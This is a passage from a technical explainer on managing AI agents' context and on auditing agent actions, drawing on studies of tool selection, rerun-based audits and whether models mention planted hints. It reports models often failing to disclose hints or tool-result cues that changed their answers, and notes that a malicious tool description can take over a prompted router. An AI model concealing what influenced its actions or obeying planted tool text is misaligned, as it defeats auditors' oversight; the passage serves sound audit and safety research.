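The models were also poor at setting up the fresh context themselves. When the researchers offered them a tool for consulting a copy and told them to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in only 24% of cases. Its messages never stated the person's race or gender, but a third contained gendered pronouns, and some left out the question. In the disputes, the models seldom consulted a copy, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. It would probably be safer for the harness to start the fresh context and fill it from a fixed list of fields. So far, the evidence for self-blinding comes from one-word answers by two older models, not from agents working through long tasks.

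### What cutting can cost

Some of the removed text may have been useful. In the part of Rai's experiment where agents wrote scripts, each tool description included a note on the form of the tool's output. Removing these notes lowered Gemma's success rate from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, but hardly affected Qwen's. Removing them also increased total token use for all three models, so a shorter description can lead to a longer run. In the earlier experiment on access rules, an agent failed every attempt without the one document that stated how the rules were meant to work.

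An agent also can't use a tool or skill it doesn't know about. Xu and colleagues had a program shortlist 16 tools for the agent from their largest catalog, which had 2,048. When the program matched words in the request to words in the tool specifications, the shortlist included all the required tools only 19.4% of the time. Choosing a service first and then ranking its tools raised this to 77.8%, which still left more than a fifth of cases impossible to solve. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method tested became less accurate as the catalog grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tools.

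An agent that does its own searching also has to detect that something is missing from its context. Anthropic recommends listing the available services in the system prompt, which puts back a little of the removed text.

Selection can work well with small catalogs, where Rai's trained router left out a needed tool in only 3 of 119 tasks. But recovering from a miss can be slow. With 2,000 tools, the router setup was 14 times slower in an early version that could request more tools without limit. Rai also found that a malicious tool description could completely control a router that was an ordinary prompted language model. Such a router has to read the text it keeps from the agent, so unwanted influence can shift from the agent's decision to the router's.

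### Choosing what to load for the accounting office

Suppose the accounting office has connected its agent to more services, and the agent now has 60 tools. The first step is to keep in the agent's context any information it would otherwise have no reason to look for. For example, the agent won't search for a rule that payments over a certain amount need approval if nothing suggests that the rule exists.

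For each tool, the office can compare two risks. Let p be the share of tasks that need the tool, m the chance that such a task fails because the search doesn't supply it, and h the chance that the tool's specification spoils a task that doesn't need it. Loading the tool from the start leads to fewer failures if

p × m > (1 − p) × h

Suppose m is 5%. Xu and colleagues found an average loss of 17.5 points from adding 120 tools, or about 0.15 points per tool, so h could be 0.15%. The two sides are then equal when p is about 3%. The office's agent needs to send email in 20% of its tasks, which gives 1.0% on the left and 0.12% on the right, so the email tool should be loaded. It needs to convert currency in 1% of tasks, which gives 0.05% on the left and about 0.15% on the right, so the agent can search for that tool when it needs it.

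This formula is only a rough guide, because h varies by model and similar tools probably do more harm than unrelated ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, h may be close to zero, in which case the only reason to hold tools back is to save tokens and time. The formula doesn't account for either, so following it may leave more tools loaded than the three to five that Anthropic recommends.

The table applies the same approach to the rest of the office's context. In the late-fee decision, a new task, the agent recommends whether to charge a client for paying late.

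| Item | Choice | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| File and email tools | Load from the start | Anthropic recommends this for common tools; the formula is untested |
| About 50 rarely used tools | Find by search, with the services named in the system prompt | Token savings: yes. Better success: only for some models |
| Tool descriptions | Keep purpose and guidelines, drop examples | Yes, on older models; the best version varied by task |
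| Invoice-check and quarter-report skills | Open bodies on demand and keep the descriptions short | The effect of two remaining descriptions is untested |
| Rule on approving payments | Always load | Untested |
| Note that backups run at night | Remove | Untested; experiments on context files removed larger sections |
| User's job title | Load only for tasks where it matters | Profiles increased agreement in some chat models; untested for this agent |
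| Late-fee decision | Fresh context with the due date, payment date, contract terms and fee policy | Yes, for one-word decisions by two older models; untested for agents |

The fresh context for the late fee leaves out, for example, a memory note that the client is a friend of the owner. It must include any extension the office has granted, or the copy will recommend a fee the client doesn't owe. Before adopting the smaller context, the office should run the same tasks several times with each version. Some of those tasks should need a rarely used tool or an unusual fact, because a test of only everyday tasks would miss most of the harm that cutting context can cause.

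## What an audit of an agent's action has to record and test

An auditor of an agent's action usually starts with a log of the agent's calls and their results. This log can't show the effect of text that was only loaded into the agent's context, because it has no event for text the agent never opened or called. The auditor can't rely on the agent's own explanation either. In an October 2026 test, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in only 10% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer. The auditor therefore needs a record complete enough to rerun the agent without the text, and enough runs to distinguish the text's influence from ordinary variation.

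### An influence without an event

*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines an audit record as a series of entries, each a partial observation of one or more steps in a run. An unopened skill is not part of any step, so even a log that covers every step has no entry for the skill's influence. If the accounting office's agent looks through the invoices because of the invoice-check description, its log can be identical to the log of a run in which it would have looked through them anyway.

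If the text makes an agent leave something out, as the exchange about penguins did in Yin's experiment, the log contains no unusual action to investigate.

Many logs also lack the text itself. Under OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, developers have to opt in to recording tool definitions (*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*) and system instructions (*Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*). A log made without these options could show that the office's agent opened eleven invoices, but not that anyone had installed a skill about checking them.

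### What a rerun needs

To test whether a piece of text changed what the agent did, the auditor has to remove that text and keep everything else the same, which requires more than a list of files.

| What to record | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step, in order | The wording and position of other text can change the result |
| The full text and version of every tool specification and skill, used or not | The unused items are the ones to test, and their owners may edit them later |
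| The harness version and its settings | The harness decides what to load and when to shorten a long conversation |
| The exact model version and its provider | Models react differently to the same text |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, response limit and any random seed | These settings affect how often the agent makes a decision |
| Tool results and the starting state of the files | Both sides of the comparison have to begin from the same place |

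The most reliable source for the first two rows is the request that the harness sends to the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that intercepts these requests, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent's software logs. The recorder saves each run as a folder of files and can sign the folder, which makes later changes detectable.

Some recorders keep only a hash, a short code computed from a text that changes if the text does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing hashes of the skills and packages loaded when an action ran. A hash can confirm that a copy of a skill is the right version, but it can't be used to recover a lost copy, so someone also has to keep the text. Where privacy rules prevent that, Jarmak recommends that the record show whether evidence was withheld by policy or never captured by the system.

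With a complete record, an auditor can replay a run from stored responses or call the model again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) replays a run by computing a hash of each request, including the system message, the model's name and the tool definitions, and returning the recorded response if the hash matches. This reproduces the original run exactly, but it can't test the effect of removing text. If the invoice-check description is removed, the request no longer matches and the system has no stored response to return. Measuring a presence effect therefore requires calling the model again.

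The provider may have changed the model by the time an auditor calls it again months later. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls such a run "a new experiment, not a reproduction." The auditor should therefore rerun the model both with and without the text and compare the new runs with each other. Comparing new runs without the text to the old log would mix the effect of the text with that of any change in the model. If the agent no longer takes the original action even with the text in place, this test can't explain why it took that action before.

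*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends reporting how often a replayed model picks the recorded action, since hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature 0. A model on the auditor's own machine can reproduce a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Reruns also need harmless stand-ins for tools that change things, or the office's agent might email its clients again on every rerun.

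### How often models mention a planted hint

Jarmak points out that asking a model afterwards why it acted is a different operation from rerunning its decision on the recorded inputs, though asking would be much easier. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is a better source. To test it, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

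Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. One type was metadata, a tag before the question labeled as the answer key. According to the main judge, a language model, when a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it in 69.9% of cases for metadata, 53.9% for a professor's supposed opinion, and 35.5% for a claim about their own earlier answer.

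These higher rates don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on how responses are judged, since a second scoring method put it at 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hints. Young also used only one run without a hint for comparison, so some of the changed answers may have been due to chance.

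Whether an auditor reads the reasoning trace or the final answer makes an even larger difference. In a rough count of keywords, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found a similar gap after adding a misleading sentence to medical questions. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, models failed to mention it in 2% to 19% of reasoning traces and in 10% to 93% of visible responses. Providers of the leading closed models withhold the full reasoning, so an outside auditor often has only the less informative text.

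An auditor can't tell whether an added hint influenced a response just because the response doesn't mention it. Among responses that didn't mention the hint, 61% to 88% adopted the wrong answer when the hint merely asserted it, but only 2% to 15% did when the hint gave made-up medical evidence.

### The newest models, and cues in the system prompt

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on 1,708 questions that came with a user's suggested answer. They told each model to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on. They also removed the suggestion and asked again four times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer originally but in at most one of the four reruns.

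| Model | Named an influential suggestion | Named one that didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

The last column is needed because a model could name every suggestion and never miss an influential one. The researchers combine the two rates into a balanced accuracy:

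balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions named + share of other suggestions not named) / 2

For Claude Opus 5.5, this is (0.10 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.54, and random guessing would give 0.50. GPT-5.5 did best, at 0.66.

Four reruns can't fully rule out chance. If a model gives an answer half the time whatever the user suggests, there is a 5 in 16 chance that the answer appears at most once in four reruns. The suggestion would then wrongly count as influential, and a correct statement that the model hadn't relied on it would count as an omission. Suggestions seldom changed the leading models' answers, so even a few misclassified questions could affect the results, but they are unlikely to account for a rate as low as 10%.

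Some tests put the cue in the system prompt, where a harness puts its text. When the cue was an answer key marked for grading only, GPT-5 mentioned it in none of the 8 cases where it influenced the answer, and GPT-5 mini in none of 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it in 92% of 40 such cases, although it had mentioned only 8% of influential user suggestions. How accurately a model reports the influence of one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it reports the influence of another.

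Training can improve these statements, but it has not yet done so for statements about text in the system prompt. Zhou, Sang and colleagues used the results of their reruns to correct the final line of a model's answers, then trained the model on the corrected versions. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for user suggestions, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt, which the training examples didn't include. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend using such statements only to supplement reruns.

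Agents also pick up cues from tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by putting signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or a tool result. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the signs came from a tool. The share of answers that followed the preference without recording that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded the decision less often when the preference was in the user's message.

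*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of what researchers call unfaithful reasoning is merely incomplete. Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. With more sampled reasoning traces, mentions of a professor's opinion became much easier to find, but mentions of metadata hints hardly did. The automatic detection of these mentions was unreliable, however, with a precision of 36%. An account that omits the text that changed an action is as unhelpful as a false one to an auditor looking for that text.

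An agent's stated reason may also come after it has settled on an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly interrupted gpt-oss-20b while it reasoned about its next move in a small grid, and measured which move it would choose at that point. In 753 decisions where the model clearly announced a move in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The reasoning before that point could still have shaped the choice, but the announcement doesn't show when or why the model chose the move.

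All these planted hints point to an answer or a preference, which gives the model something definite to mention, whereas the invoice-check description doesn't point to any particular action. Nobody has yet measured how often agents mention the influence of tools and skills they never used, but there is little reason to expect them to report it more completely than they report the hints.

### Comparing two traces step by step

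If the agent's account can't be trusted, an auditor can compare what the agent did with and without the added text. Zhou, Liu and colleagues automated this comparison in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (May 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on each of 49 programming tasks once with a relevant skill and once without.

1. **Label the events.** The program sorts everything in a trace into reading, writing, searching, executing and thinking.
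2. **Divide the trace into phases.** Fixed rules mark where the agent is getting oriented, implementing, validating, debugging or finishing. For example, an edit after a failed test belongs to debugging.
3. **Align the traces.** The program matches phases of the same type. Within them, it matches passages of reasoning with similar wording, along with the actions that follow.
4. **Record the divergences.** A divergence is a difference in the file the agent acted on, in what it wrote or in the result, or an action that appears in only one trace.
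5. **Look for patterns.** Five sets of rules compare each divergence with the skill's text and the task. One divergence can match several patterns.

| Pattern | What the rules look for in the run with the skill | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | Steps from the skill that the other run omits | 0.22 |
| Edge-case prompting | Added checks for special cases that the skill lists | 3.80 |
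| Redundant exploration | More work that leads to nearly the same code | 0.86 |
| Surface anchoring | Text copied from the skill into code where it doesn't fit | 3.76 |
| Concept bleed | Files or content that the task didn't request | 2.02 |

The share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points on average, and it did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. In the same traces, the program found 696 divergences and 522 instances of the five patterns. Of the 522, 415 came from the 37 tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without a skill, so the pass rate had little room to rise.

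The main weakness is that the agent ran only once in each condition, so ordinary variation between runs must have produced some of the 696 divergences. Zhou, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a descriptive contrast, not an estimate of a causal effect. A simple control would align two runs without the skill. If these differed in 10 places per task, the skill would account for only about 4 of the average 14 divergences per task.

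The patterns are somewhat better evidence than the raw count, because several of them require a match with the skill's text. But each skill covers the same subject as its task, so an agent might add some of the listed checks even without the skill. Running the rules with the two traces swapped would show how often the rules find a match by chance.

The labels also don't predict harm well. On one task, the program found ten cases of surface anchoring, a pattern it labels destructive, yet the share of tests passed rose from 73% to 91%. On the only task where the skill did damage, the share fell from 100% to 80%, and the program matched no pattern. In the trace, the agent appears to have stopped when it reached the skill's closing step and skipped its usual validation.

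An agent that copies a skill's text has read it, so these results mostly concern the effect of using a skill. The same method could measure the effect of a skill's mere presence in context by comparing several runs that load only skill descriptions with several runs that load no skills.

### Testing again when the context changes

A quality or safety result holds for the context in which someone measured it. Suppose the accounting office runs its agent 300 times and it never sends a document to the wrong client. If the true error rate were 1%, a clean record would have a probability of only

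0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the office can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% on tasks like these. If it then installs a calendar tool, the 300 runs no longer describe the agent it is using, even if no task ever calls the tool. A quick check might not reveal a problem. If the tool's presence raised the error rate to 2%, 50 new runs would still have a 36% chance of showing no error, and the office would need about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

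Repeating every test after every small edit would be too expensive for most developers. The office could collect several additions, test them together, and test them separately only if the agent's behavior changes. The combined test should compare the agent's individual steps as well as its success rates, and include repeated runs with the old context.

Some changes to the context don't come from the developer. An outside service can edit its tool's description, and a harness update can alter the system prompt. Comparing each item's hash with its hash from the last test would reveal these changes and show that a new test is due.

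This also applies to safety tests. A refusal rate measured in plain conversation may not hold once tools are listed, and folder names or fake records that reveal a test are also part of the context. The safest choice is to test the agent with all the tools, skills and metadata it will have when deployed, including those the test doesn't need.

Existing tools support parts of this procedure. *Chronicle* (2026) lets developers change one component of a recorded run while holding the rest fixed, which neither ordinary logging nor a fresh run allows. It is meant to check whether a change fixes a known failure, but a new tool could affect tasks that have never failed. NovaFabric can compare two runs and return a code that an automated release process can act on. Neither is a release test for text that the agent never uses, and published examples of developers running such a test are hard to find.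 The closest planned study is Lee and colleagues' test of unrequested actions.

### An average effect and a single action

An auditor might claim that the invoice-check description makes the agent look through invoices more often. This claim is about an average, so testing it needs a controlled ablation on tasks like the office's own, but not a record of any particular day.

Suppose instead that a client asks why the agent opened their invoices on Tuesday. The claim that the description caused that one action is harder to support, because nobody can observe what the agent would have done on Tuesday without it. The rates only set limits on the probability. In 100 runs, the agent looks through the invoices 30 times with the description and 12 times without it. At most 12 of those 30 runs would have gone the same way without the description, so it made the difference in at least 18 of them,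 or 60%. In general, if p₁ is the rate with the text and p₀ the rate without it, the chance that the text was necessary for an observed action lies between

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and (1 − p₀) / p₁

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. For the office, the upper limit is 1, because the description could also have prevented some checks that the agent would otherwise have made. These limits treat the two rates as exact. With 100 runs on each side, the true difference could be as small as 7 points, which would lower the minimum to about a quarter.

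Tuesday may not have been typical either. Suppose the context that day included a message from the client disputing a total. When the auditor reruns the agent from that context, the agent looks through the invoices in 90% of runs with the description and 85% without it. The chance that the description was necessary for the action is only between 6% and 17%. The description still has a large average effect, but it probably didn't cause this action. Claims about one action therefore depend much more on a complete record than claims about average effects do.

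The auditor also has to choose where to restart the run. Shah's method resamples the agent's decision at each step, lets the run continue, and measures how often the outcome changes. Resampling an early step also gives every later decision a chance to change, so an irrelevant early step can seem responsible. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. The auditor can then remove the description from the context at that step and compare the outcomes with and without it. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

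A restart can come too late to reveal a description's influence, because once the agent has written that it should check the totals, removing the description changes little. Many attribution scores miss this influence too. Linzmayer and Elhadad turned this problem into a test, using 40 reasoning traces in which a small DeepSeek model had adopted a planted wrong answer without mentioning the sentence that suggested it. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question with that sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still reached the wrong answer, the influence was already in the reasoning.

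The median probability of the wrong answer reached one half about a third of the way through the trace with made-up evidence, and about 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. The researchers did not compare these with ordinary traces, so part of the later rise may reflect when models normally settle on an answer. They studied single traces only after establishing an average effect, choosing questions where repeated runs had shown that the sentence made the wrong answer more likely.

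An auditor could do the same with the office's agent by moving its first lines of reasoning into a context without the description. The auditor could also repeat Tuesday's run with the same random seed and only the description removed, but this would show just one of many ways the run could have gone, because once one word differs, the same random numbers apply to different choices. The auditor can report how likely it is that the description made the difference on Tuesday, but can't be certain.
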